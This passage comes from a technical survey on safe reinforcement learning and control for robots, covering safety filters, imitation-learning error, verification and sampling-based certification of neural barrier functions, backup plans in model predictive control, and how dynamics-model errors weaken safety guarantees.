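Across 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks, FDPI had the lowest average cost of nine algorithms and almost tied for the highest return. Cost is the average number of violating steps per episode at the end of training. The table shows two of the tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal or push an object to it without touching hazards. PPO, SAC and DSAC-T are general reinforcement learning algorithms, here with a penalty on cost.

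| Algorithm | Goal: cost | Goal: return | Push: cost | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 5.55 | 3.8 | 5.17 | 1.9 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 0.09 | 14.7 | 2.27 | 14.5 |
| DSAC-T, penalty | 0.58 | 24.7 | 0.38 | 21.1 |
| FDPI without the dual policy | 0.61 | 26.5 | 0.78 | 19.1 |
| FDPI | 0.09 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 22.7 |

The last two rows are the best test of the paradox because they differ only in the dual policy. Without it, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every task. Adding it raised their share about tenfold in most tasks. The learned function's errors also clustered more tightly around zero in the four tasks where Yang and colleagues measured them. The drop in cost is clear in the goal task, but in the push task it is smaller than the spread between the five training runs.

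More failures in the training data do not always make the learned policy safer. Activating the dual policy at 50% instead of 95% raised the average normalised cost over eight tasks from 0.003 to 0.020, and doubling the permitted divergence raised it to 0.060. Yang and colleagues suspect that the data then differ too much from what the original policy would produce.

All this takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. A robot that learns in the real world cannot crash on purpose, and engineers may put a safety filter between its policy and its motors from the first day. The training data then contain no safety violations.

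### How training selects a critic's errors

Many reinforcement learning programs train the policy against a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward or cost of each action. Even if the critic's errors average zero across all actions, the policy tends to choose actions that the critic rates too favourably. Suppose ten actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates then averages about 6.9. A policy trained to minimise the estimate picks that action, and bootstrapping passes the low figure on to earlier states.

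In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias by comparing critics' estimates with the average cost of 1,000 simulated episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training for both constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. They argue that underestimating cost is worse than overestimating reward because high-reward actions that break the constraint look safe.

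Their algorithm stores recently visited unsafe states and raises the estimated cost of states that resemble them. This brought the estimates close to the true values and reduced violations. Adding a constant to every estimate worked less well. It lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. It seems the correction has to be concentrated on dangerous states. But the memory can only hold failures that have already happened, so it does not help a robot that trains behind a perfect filter.

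Such a filter also creates a gap in the training data, because it replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action. Many different proposals then have the same outcome, and the critic's data contain only safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) shows that the critic can become flat outside the safe set, so the policy gets no signal about which way to correct an unsafe proposal. In the paper's demonstration, the proposed actions stayed outside the safe set through 50 policy updates.

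A safety filter can hide a policy's failure to learn to avoid collisions. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, behind a filter that prevented every collision. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

A filter with a learned critic can have the opposite gap. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm use camera images to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. The usual method trains the filter's critic on data from a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. At run time, the filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions, such as dragging the bag across the table, for which the critic has hardly any training data. They trained the critic on data from both policies and also smoothed the function that measures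 closeness to failure. Compared with a filter that simply switches to the safety policy, the two changes raised the rate of safe task completion from 38% to 80%.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

States missing from the training data are an old problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the copy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) explains why the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε instead of Tε. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it may lead to states that no demonstration contains, where every remaining action may be wrong too. For a 20-step braking manoeuvre with ε = 1%, that means up to 4 expected mistakes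 instead of 0.2.

The extra cost grows linearly with T if the error rate ε holds in the states that the copy itself visits and a single mistake adds little cost when the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one such mistake can add. To collect data from the states the copy visits, Ross and colleagues let the copy act, ask the expert what the copy should have done in each state, and retrain it on the answers. This algorithm, DAgger, is still widely used.

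*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid error that grows quadratically with the number of steps in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while it acts. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous controls the error can grow exponentially, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. The proof concerns smooth, deterministic policies learned from recordings alone, without knowledge of the dynamics. In its core example, the recordings fit two different systems, and any policy that copies the expert well destabilises one of them. The problem disappears if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out.

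### Distilled filters, where errors fade

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network that imitates a safety filter does not drift into unsafe states when it runs alone, contrary to what the results above suggest.

The goal was to remove the safety filter after training because it is slow for teams of robots. It solves one joint problem for all the robots, which takes 16.9 ms for 20 robots, a third of the control period, whereas each robot's own network needs 0.6 ms. The filter stays on during training, and the policy learns from the safe actions that the robots executed. The policy also learns to copy the filter's outputs in artificial states that place robots close to, and heading towards, obstacles, walls or each other. Generating these states requires no driving, so it causes no crashes.

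Let ν be how much faster the unfiltered policy loses safety margin than the barrier condition allows. For obstacles and walls, ν is at most the distance between the policy's action and the filter's, wherever the filter's action meets the condition. A step of length Δt then misses the condition by e = νΔt. Let α set how fast the margin may shrink, and let ν̄ be the largest value of ν. With a = αΔt, the floor −e/a becomes −ν̄/α. Past errors are multiplied by 1 − a at each step, so this floor holds however long the run lasts. In the experiments, α was 3 per second and the margin around obstacles was 0.075 m. The policy could therefore miss the condition by anything less than 0.225 m/s at every step without hitting an obstacle.

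Training only makes ν small on average over the training states. To get from there to the deployed robots, Gadipudi and colleagues assume coverage: at every step, the probability that the deployed system is in any given set of states is at most C times that set's share of the training distribution. With ρ for the margin, the probability of having collided with a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

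C × (mean of ν² over the training states) / (αρ)².

For a policy with five robots and four obstacles, the root mean square of ν was 0.05 m/s. The proof needs coverage only for the mean of ν², and for obstacles the measured C was at most 0.83. The bound is about 4% per step. Summed over an episode of 1,000 steps, it far exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee for the episode as a whole. In simulation, 0.7% of episodes had a collision.

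The results were better with three robots or fewer. Policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings, while a competing method that penalises approaching the constraints during training collided in up to 44% of episodes. With 300 episodes per setting, observing no collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1%. The policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles, and also ran with 16 robots without retraining. The next table shows which part of the training mattered.

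| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed safe actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic and copying the filter | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Executed safe actions and copying the filter | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Copying the filter only | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Copying the filter near collisions accounted for most of the difference. The policy that did only this was the safest with 16 robots, but 92.6% of its robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method.

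These findings are consistent with the theory of imitation learning, which assumes different conditions. In that theory, every departure from the expert is an error, whereas a robot can leave the filter's path and still be safe. The barrier condition also requires the robot to regain lost margin, and this recovery keeps u small in Ross and colleagues' bound. The designer also knows the dynamics and can query the filter in any state, so the training data need not follow the expert's path. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues depends on the learner having neither advantage.

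Collisions return when the training data no longer cover the states the policy visits. The five-robot policy had a collision rate of 16.3% when it ran with 16 robots. Its loss on the training states was unchanged, but the root mean square of ν in the states it visited had risen from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s.

The proof of the collision bound also assumes that robots set their velocity directly and can therefore stop or turn back within one step. The braking car cannot, and its errors add up over the whole stop. For robots that control their acceleration, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a similar floor, but the effect of the time step alone can use up nearly all of a 0.1 m margin, so they rely on measured collision rates instead. In tests on real quadrotors with no filter, 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow gap between obstacles, and the policy steered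 them into each other.

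## Checking the learned function: proofs, sampling and backup controllers

Better training data can make a learned function more accurate, but its largest remaining error is unknown. An engineer can try to prove that the trained function meets the barrier condition in every state, or estimate from samples how often it fails. The engineer can also keep a backup plan ready, so that the network's errors cannot make the machine unsafe. Proofs have so far worked only for small networks and few state variables, and a guarantee based on sampling allows for a small share of unsafe states. All three methods need a correct model of the machine.

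### Searching all states for a counterexample

The check is easier if the engineer first fixes a backup policy, such as full braking. The learned function ĥ is then a valid barrier function if no state x with ĥ(x) ≥ 0 is a failure, and the backup policy leads from every such state to a next state where ĥ is also at least zero (the barrier condition with a = 1). Any such state that breaks either requirement is a counterexample. If a program can show that no counterexample exists, the induction proof holds for the trained network, whatever its training error.

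No program can test infinitely many states one at a time, so verifiers exploit the structure of the network. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). A neuron is therefore either on, with output z, or off, with output 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function, and computers can search a linear problem for counterexamples quickly. Mixed-integer linear programming treats the pattern as part of the problem. It gives each neuron a variable s that can only be 0 or 1. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

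y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

force y to equal max(0, z). The solver tries s = 0 and s = 1 for one neuron after another and drops a branch as soon as it can rule out a counterexample there.

In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the work. A network with 64 neurons has up to 2^64 patterns, about 18 billion billion. The problem contains this network twice, once for the current state and once for the next.

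In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary ĥ = 0. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks only the linear pieces of the network that this boundary passes through, testing on each piece that the system's motion does not point out of the set. The method determined whether each of 24 networks was valid, and seven were not. But in a system with four variables, widening a single hidden layer from 16 to 48 neurons multiplied the run time by about 1,000. Checking a network with two layers of 12 neurons for a six-variable system took about 1,600 times as long as checking one with two layers of 32 neurons for a two-variable system.

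Bound propagation avoids the on/off choices. For a small region of states, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. For a ReLU neuron whose input z ranges from −1 to 3, the output lies between 0 and 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 the upper bound is 0.75 too high, but if the verifier splits the region there, the bounds become exact in both halves. A region passes if the lower bound on the barrier condition is at least zero throughout. If the bounds neither confirm the condition nor prove a violation, the verifier splits the region and tries again.

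Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extended this technique to smooth neurons and to the network's slope, which the continuous-time condition requires, in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They verified one network with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 seconds, whereas a general-purpose solver for arithmetic formulas needed over ten minutes. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and the solver timed out on it. The slowest case also had only two layers of 64 neurons, but it took 36 minutes and 3 million regions, compared with 1,432 regions for the fastest, so the difficulty depends on the controlled system as well as the network.

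When the state space is split into regions, their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the grids used in exact methods. With 100 pieces along each axis, there are 10,000 regions for two variables and a trillion for six. Verifiers reduce the number by splitting finely only where the condition is close to failing. Even so, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies stability certificates in a similar way, states that formal verification can become intractable as the number of variables grows.

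### Retraining on the counterexamples

A counterexample is also useful training data, because it marks a state where the network is wrong. Yang (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used counterexamples this way in a training loop and obtained verified functions for all nine tasks of a new benchmark. A fast search looks for counterexamples by following the gradient towards larger violations, and the network trains on those it finds. The slow exact verifier runs only when the fast search finds nothing. But a gradient search explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points, so it can miss violations elsewhere. The slow verifier run then produces only one more counterexample instead of a proof, and training resumes.

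Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, replace the gradient search with a map of the violations. They check which random states violate the conditions and train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the result. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the boxes they agree on cover most of the violating region. The network then trains on counterexamples from all of these boxes. The boxes only guide the training, and the exact verifier still provides the proof.

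The next table compares the two searches. "Certified" is the share of truly safe states that the verified set includes. A state is truly safe if the backup policy, starting there, causes no violation in 100 simulated steps. All the networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the time limit was 150 minutes.

| System | Variables | Gradient search: certified | Time | Enumeration: certified | Time |
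|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 4 min | 97.4% | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 97 min | 94.6% | 21 min |
| Model race car | 4 | none | over 150 min | 61.6% | 29 min |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 139 min | 45.0% | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 133 min | 69.9% | 29 min |

The gain is mostly in time. For the robot arm, training on uniformly sampled counterexamples produced no verified function within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration needed about 2,130. The proofs are still conservative. More than half of the cart's safe states are missing from its verified set, so a filter that uses this set would intervene in many situations that are not dangerous. Clement and colleagues attribute this weak result to the curved boundary of the violating region, which boxes fit poorly.

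### A verified filter on a race car

Clement and colleagues then used the race car's network as a safety filter on a one-tenth-scale vehicle. The network's inputs are the car's sideways distance from its planned path, its heading error, and the free space to its left and right. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed steering would lead to. If that state is outside the verified set, a backup controller steers towards the middle of the free space instead.

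In a physics simulator with random obstacles, disturbed sensor readings and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the car collided in all five runs without the filter and in none of the five with it. With so few runs, the result with the filter is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of 45%. On a real circuit new to the car, it followed its path in a run without obstacles and steered around six obstacles in another, with no violations.

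The theorem behind the filter assumes that the dynamics network equals the real dynamics at every state in the verified set. But this network is also a learned approximation, trained on sampled data to predict what the car does under the backup controller. The verifier checks ĥ against this network rather than the car itself. The proof therefore removes the approximation error of ĥ but introduces the error of the dynamics network.

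Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin to absorb that error. Suppose the dynamics network is off by at most η, and ĥ changes by at most L times the distance between two states. If the verifier checks that ĥ ≥ Lη at the predicted next state, then ĥ is at least zero at the real one. But η is again a worst-case error over all states, which training does not provide. Without the margin, a single prediction error can take the car out of the verified set, where the proof does not apply because the verifier checked the conditions only inside the set.

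In the simulator, the backup controller on its own collided in four of the five runs, although the theorem implies that it keeps the car safe from every verified state. Either these runs began outside the verified set or the verified model did not describe them. The second explanation is plausible because the model assumes that the free corridor has constant width, while obstacles narrow it as the car drives. The car in the experiment also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the verified set, and the theorem does not cover braking. The collision-free runs are therefore evidence for the filter and emergency braking together, but only weak evidence for the theorem's assumptions.

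### Counting failures in a sample

For systems with more variables, engineers usually test the learned safe set instead of proving it correct. They draw N random states from it, simulate the safety policy from each one and count the failures.

Suppose that more than a fraction p of the set is unsafe. Each sample then passes with a probability below 1 − p, so the chance that all N samples pass is below (1 − p)^N. An engineer who accepts a probability b of being misled by a lucky sample needs (1 − p)^N ≤ b, which gives

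N ≥ ln(1/b) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/b)/p.

For p = 0.001 and b = 0.000001, N is 13,809. If all N samples pass, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − b that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe.

The formula doesn't include the number of state variables or the size of the network, so sampling still works when these are too large for a proof. Raising the confidence by lowering b from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles N. Lowering p requires many more samples, because N grows in proportion to 1/p.

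A single failure does not have to end the test. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow k failures if

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^{N−i} ≤ b,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The left side is the chance of seeing at most k failures when exactly a fraction p of the set is unsafe. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)^N. For the numbers above, one failure raises N from 13,809 to about 16,700.

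Tolerating some failures can make the certified set much larger. In a simulation of three cars with nine state variables, Lin and Bansal certified a set with a volume of 0.56 as 99.999% safe when they tolerated no failures. Accepting 99.974% safety raised the volume to 0.81. They also prove that conformal prediction gives the same bound. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out samples to bound the errors on new samples from the same distribution.

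### Correcting the learned function

If the policy fails from too many sampled states, the engineer can raise the safety threshold to δ, the highest value of ĥ at any of those states. The corrected set contains only states with ĥ > δ.

The formula for N still applies, even though the samples determine δ. If exactly a fraction p of all states in the sampled region are both unsafe and rated above some level, the threshold δ ends up below that level only when all N samples miss those states, which has probability (1 − p)^N.

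This can work well for the braking car whose learned ĥ is 0.5 m too high everywhere. Suppose an engineer samples 13,809 states that ĥ classifies as safe, at speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 100 m. About 60 of them are false-safe, and the highest ĥ among these is likely to be about 0.49. Requiring ĥ > 0.49 leaves an error of about a centimetre and reduces the impact speed from 2.2 to 0.3 m/s.

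This method works best when the error is constant. If ĥ were exact except in one small region where it was 0.5 m too high, the correction would subtract almost 0.5 m from its value at every state. Lin and Bansal report this sensitivity to outliers and reduce it by retraining the network on the simulated outcomes, with more weight on errors that make a state look safer than it is. They tested this on a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones. No part of the original network's set reached 99.99% safety, but after retraining, a set with a volume of 0.19 reached that level.

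In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) apply the conformal correction to much larger systems. They improve on DeepReach by also training the network on approximate values of V, which they get by simulating many action sequences and keeping the best. The table gives the share of the state space that they could certify as at least 99.9% safe.

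| Simulated system | Variables | DeepReach | With simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving vertically | 2, plus a constant | 0% | 24.6% |
| Race car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

In both cases with a zero, DeepReach had learned a badly wrong function, and the correction rejected it completely. The drone's true safe set fills 26.2% of its state space, so the improved network lost very little there. These networks have three layers of 512 neurons, far more than the verified networks for the race car and the robot arm.

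### Why a small unsafe share can still cause frequent accidents

The sampling result applies to states drawn at random, but a machine in use does not visit states at random. Only 0.44% of the states that the car's uncorrected ĥ classifies as safe in the range above are false-safe, so an engineer could correctly certify this function as at least 99.5% safe. However, a car that brakes only when a filter using this ĥ forces it to would hit the wall on every approach.

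The test had simulated full braking from random starting points, most of them far from the wall. In use, the safety policy takes over only after the task policy has driven the car to the boundary. If coverage holds with a constant C, as in the proof by Gadipudi and colleagues, the share of unsafe states among those the machine visits is at most Cp. With p = 0.001, this bound is useless once C reaches 1,000, because Cp is then at least 1. C can be much larger than that for a filter that often acts at the boundary.

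A certificate based on samples applies only to the distribution they were drawn from, so it does not carry over when conditions change. For example, a delivery robot that moves from wide corridors to narrow ones will encounter states that were rare in the sample. The engineer can draw samples from the new distribution, but has to know it beforehand. Drawing more samples from the old distribution only makes the estimate for the old conditions more precise.

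It is therefore useful to test the complete filter as well. Feng and colleagues ran their simulated race car 30 times from certified states, using a task policy that crashed in every run without the filter. With the filter, the car did not crash in any of the 25-second runs. This is encouraging, but 30 runs without a crash can only rule out crash rates above about 10% at 95% confidence.

### Keeping a feasible plan in reserve

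At every step, model predictive control uses the dynamics model to compute the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, subject to the safety constraints. It applies the first action and then computes a new sequence. The optimisation can be too slow for a fast machine, so engineers train networks to imitate its results, which brings back the approximation error.

One way to handle this error is to set a limit on it beforehand and tighten the constraints accordingly. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, did this for an unstable system with two state variables and one control, which could range from −2 to 2. Based on their stability conditions, they set an error limit of 0.00026. To meet it, they used six million solved examples and a network with eight hidden layers. Tightening the constraints made only 95 points on a fine grid of starting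 states infeasible. But the guarantee holds only while the network stays within the error limit, which Yu and colleagues check by sampling.

A stored backup plan removes the need for such a limit. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, build on an earlier scheme of this kind. The controller starts with one feasible plan, meaning a sequence of actions that satisfies all constraints and ends in a terminal set, where a simple known controller can keep the machine safe forever. Each control cycle then has four steps:

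1. The network proposes a complete new plan.
2. The filter simulates the proposal with the dynamics model. It accepts the proposal if every constraint holds, the plan ends in the terminal set, and the cost is not much higher than that of the stored plan.
3. The controller applies the first action of the accepted proposal, or of the stored plan if the proposal fails the test.
4. It removes this first action, appends one action of the terminal controller and stores the result as the next backup.

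If the machine has a feasible plan now and moves exactly as predicted, the rest of that plan is still feasible one step later, and the terminal controller supplies the missing last action. By induction, the machine then always has a feasible plan, regardless of the quality of the network.

For the braking car, the terminal set consists of standing still in front of the wall. At 10 m/s and 11.5 m from the wall, the network might propose to coast for one step of 0.1 seconds and then brake fully. The car would need 11 m to stop, so the filter accepts. One step later, at 10.5 m, the network proposes the same again. The car would still need 11 m, half a metre more than it has, so the filter rejects the proposal and the controller follows the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake now. The filter does not use a learned function to decide whether a state is safe, so a false-safe state cannot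 cause it to accept an unsafe plan.

Clement and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles, and a robot arm reaching into a shelf. These systems had 4 to 14 state variables. Without the filter, the networks violated constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes. With it, the three networks tested on each benchmark violated no constraints in 3,000 episodes each. The controller used 97.2% to 99.1% of the networks' proposals. A decision took less than half a millisecond, compared with an average of 12 to 35 milliseconds for the full optimisation.

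The high acceptance rates depend on the small allowance in the cost test. For the robot arm, the filter accepted 97.1% of proposals with the allowance, but only 4.4% when a proposal had to cost no more than the stored plan. Because the allowance is at most 90% of the cost of the previous step, the total cost still falls at every step and the machine still converges to its target. The allowance affects only performance, because the constraints protect the machine whatever the cost.

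The network contributes nothing to safety here, and sometimes little to performance. When the initial plan came from a full optimisation, following it to the end also succeeded in every episode, with a cost at most 1.6% higher than model predictive control's. The network helped more when the initial plan was feasible but poor. Following such a plan gave a cost 11% to 71% higher than model predictive control's, and the network's replanning reduced that excess to between 0.1% and 5.3%.

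The guarantee also holds only if the terminal set is safe. Clement and colleagues established this for the vehicle and the robot arm. For the quadcopter and the chain of masses, they checked a dense sample of states, so the proof for these two systems still depends on sampling.

Most importantly, the induction requires the machine to arrive in exactly the state that the plan predicted. If the real brakes are weaker than the model's, the car can hit the wall while following the stored plan. In these experiments the machine always reached the predicted state, because the simulation used the filter's own model and the filter received the exact state. Clement and colleagues separately tested the robot arm with measurement noise, but only using the network without its filter, and they state that the results do not extend the guarantee to uncertain measurements.

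## What a wrong model of the dynamics does to the guarantee

No dynamics model predicts a real machine's motion exactly, and small errors at each step can add up to a crash.

### From prediction error to lost margin

Suppose the real next state lies at most a distance k from the predicted state f(x, u). (From here on, k is this distance and no longer counts time steps.) Suppose also that h changes by at most L per unit of distance between two states. The filter ensures that h is at least (1 − a) h(now) at the predicted state. At the real next state, h can be lower by at most Lk, so

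h(next) ≥ (1 − a) h(now) − Lk.

The per-step error e is therefore Lk. If the controller can regain lost margin outside the safe set, h can fall to −Lk/a but no lower.

The factor L depends on the designer's choice of h. For the braking car, h = d − v²/10 drops by v/5 metres for each extra metre per second of speed, which is 2 m at 10 m/s and 4 m at 20 m/s. Because this rate grows with speed, L is finite only if the car has a top speed.

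Suppose the real brakes achieve only 4 m/s² instead of the model's 5. After one step of 0.1 seconds at full braking from 10 m/s, the model predicts 9.5 m/s, but the car is doing 9.6. This error reduces the margin by about 0.2 m. It has the same sign at every step, and a car that is already braking fully cannot brake harder to compensate. The stopping distance is 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m instead of 10 m, so the losses add up to 2.5 m. If the car starts to brake 10 m from the wall, it hits the wall at 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h.

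A delay of 0.1 seconds between the command and the brakes adds another 1 m to the stopping distance, because the car is still moving at full speed during the delay. It now needs 13.5 m to stop, and if the command comes 10 m before the obstacle, the impact speed rises to 5.3 m/s.

### Which errors a constant bound describes badly

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the differences between simulators and real robots, lists many sources of such errors. A single number k suits some of them much better than others.

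Outside disturbances, such as gusts or bumps, fit the guarantee best because they do not depend on what the controller does. They must have a maximum size, though, and simulators often represent them as Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

Wrong parameters, such as mass, friction or braking strength, cause errors that depend on the action. Weak brakes cause no error while the car coasts and the largest error at full braking. A constant margin can cover this error, but it is larger than necessary at low speeds. Weak brakes add 10 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s, so a margin large enough for that speed also keeps the car 10 m further back at walking pace. It is better to use the correct 4 m/s² in h, if engineers know the value and wear or temperature does not change it.

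A third group consists of fast dynamics that the model leaves out. In most simulators, a motor produces the commanded torque at once, but real motors lag and their gears have some play. Manufacturers also build filters and rate limits into the firmware that users usually cannot access. The prediction error then depends on earlier commands, which are missing from the model's state.

A constant bound can describe the error caused by delay very poorly. When the car switches from coasting to full braking, the first step ends at 10 m/s instead of 9.5. After that, the delayed and current commands are the same, so the model predicts the change in speed correctly and the 0.5 m/s error occurs only once. But a bound that allows that error at every step also allows a car that never slows down, and no margin is enough for that car. The remedy is for the state to include commands already sent, so that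 the filter can predict where the car will be when a new command takes effect.

The error in a simplified physics model can jump suddenly, for example when a tyre starts to slide or when a gripper's contact with an object changes between sticking, slipping and breaking. A value of k large enough to cover sliding will be far too large for normal driving.

Actuator limits are a separate problem. A robot's maximum torque falls when its battery voltage drops, and its motor electronics cap the current to prevent damage. The filter may then output an action that the robot cannot perform. The bound k limits the prediction error, but it doesn't show whether any available action could still have kept the robot safe.

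Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a trained policy can exploit its simulator's errors. If engineers measure k with random actions, the value may therefore be too small for the trained policy.

### Input-to-state safety

Control theorists often treat model mismatch as a disturbance w added to the control input, so when the controller commands u, the machine executes u + w. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* defines the set h ≥ 0 as input-to-state safe if, for all disturbances no larger than δ, the larger set h ≥ −m(δ) is forward invariant. The enlargement m(δ) is zero without a disturbance and grows with δ.

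The ordinary barrier condition does not ensure this. In continuous time it limits how fast h can decrease, ḣ ≥ −αh. The paper's example is the one-variable system ẋ = −x + x²u, which must keep x at or below 2. With u = 0, x shrinks towards zero and h = 2 − x meets the condition. But a constant disturbance w = 1 makes x grow from 2 at a rate of −2 + 4 = 2, and the growth keeps accelerating. No finite k exists because the disturbance's effect, x²w, grows without bound as x increases, even though w itself is bounded.

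The solution is an extra term in the condition. Let p be the amount by which one unit of input changes ḣ. The controller must now satisfy, according to its model,

ḣ ≥ −αh + p²/ε₀,

where ε₀ is a positive constant. The disturbance can reduce ḣ by at most |p|δ. Completing the square shows that p²/ε₀ − |p|δ is never less than −ε₀δ²/4. On the real machine, therefore,

ḣ ≥ −αh − ε₀δ²/4,

and h cannot fall below −ε₀δ²/(4α) if the system starts in the safe set. The extra term is largest where the disturbance has the most influence. In the example, the controller u = −x² provides it with ε₀ = 1, and x then stays at or below 2.25 for any disturbance up to 1.

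A small ε₀ keeps the enlarged set close to the original one but requires stronger control action everywhere. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) proposed letting ε grow with h. They chose ε(h) = ε₀e^{λh}, which makes the extra term strong near the boundary and weak far inside the safe set. The theorem requires only that ε does not decrease as h increases.

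Their small example can be read as a vehicle approaching a wall, with h equal to its distance minus its speed. The disturbance can be as large as 3. Without the extra term or a disturbance, the vehicle comes to rest at distance 1. The table follows from their equations.

| Extra term | Lowest guaranteed h | Resting distance without disturbance | Extra braking at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε₀ = 1 | −2.25 | 2 | 1 |
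| Constant, ε₀ = 0.1 | −0.23 | 11 | 10 |
| Tunable, ε₀ = 0.14, λ = 2 | −0.20 | 1.4 | 7.4 |

The tunable version gives about the same protection as the small constant and lets the vehicle stop much closer to the wall. But it saves little braking at the boundary, and the braking it requires grows exponentially beyond it. The definition allows inputs of any size, so the proof does not cover a vehicle whose brakes cannot supply the extra force.

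Alan and colleagues then simulated a truck behind a vehicle that brakes from 15 m/s to a standstill. They designed the controllers using a simple model and tested them on a detailed one with an engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes. The ordinary barrier controller avoided a crash, but h became negative. With ε₀ = 2.5, h still fell below zero. With ε₀ = 1.5 it stayed positive, but the truck kept a longer gap even at constant speed, which would invite other drivers to cut in. The tunable controller kept h positive without the long gap.

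This is good evidence for the design, but it isn't a guarantee for the truck. Alan and colleagues do not give a value of δ for the dynamics that the simple model ignores, so the size of the enlarged set is unknown. If δ is large, the set reaches so far into the unsafe region that its invariance is of little use. The theory also covers only disturbances that act through the control input, which can include a lag in the brakes but not an error in how the model computes distance from speed.

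### Carrying a certificate from a simple model to the full one

Engineers often leave fast dynamics out of the model so that training takes less compute. For example, a drone's policy might learn in a model where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the real drone, a separate low-level controller has to produce that tilt.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much of a probabilistic guarantee survives this step. Suppose the policy stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ in the simple model, where δ is now a probability. On the full model, the probability is at least

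1 − δ − M(E₀ + βD)/(1 − q).

E₀ is the expected difference between the commanded and actual tilt at the start. At each step, the low-level controller reduces this tracking error to at most a fraction q of its previous value, while a change in the command adds at most β times its size. D is an upper bound on the expected total size of these changes. M converts a tracking error into a difference between the two models' probabilities for the next position and speed.

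The proof adds up these differences over time. At each step, the difference between the two models' probabilities grows by at most M times the current tracking error. The initial error contributes at most E₀(1 + q + q² + …) = E₀/(1 − q) to the sum of tracking errors, and each change in the command contributes in the same way. The probability of a safe run therefore differs between the models by at most M times this sum.

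The theorem needs several assumptions besides good tracking:

- The drone's position and speed do not affect how it tilts.
- The simple model is exactly right whenever the actual tilt equals the commanded one.
- Both models start from the same distribution of positions and speeds.
- M is finite, so a slightly different tilt only slightly changes the probabilities of the next state.

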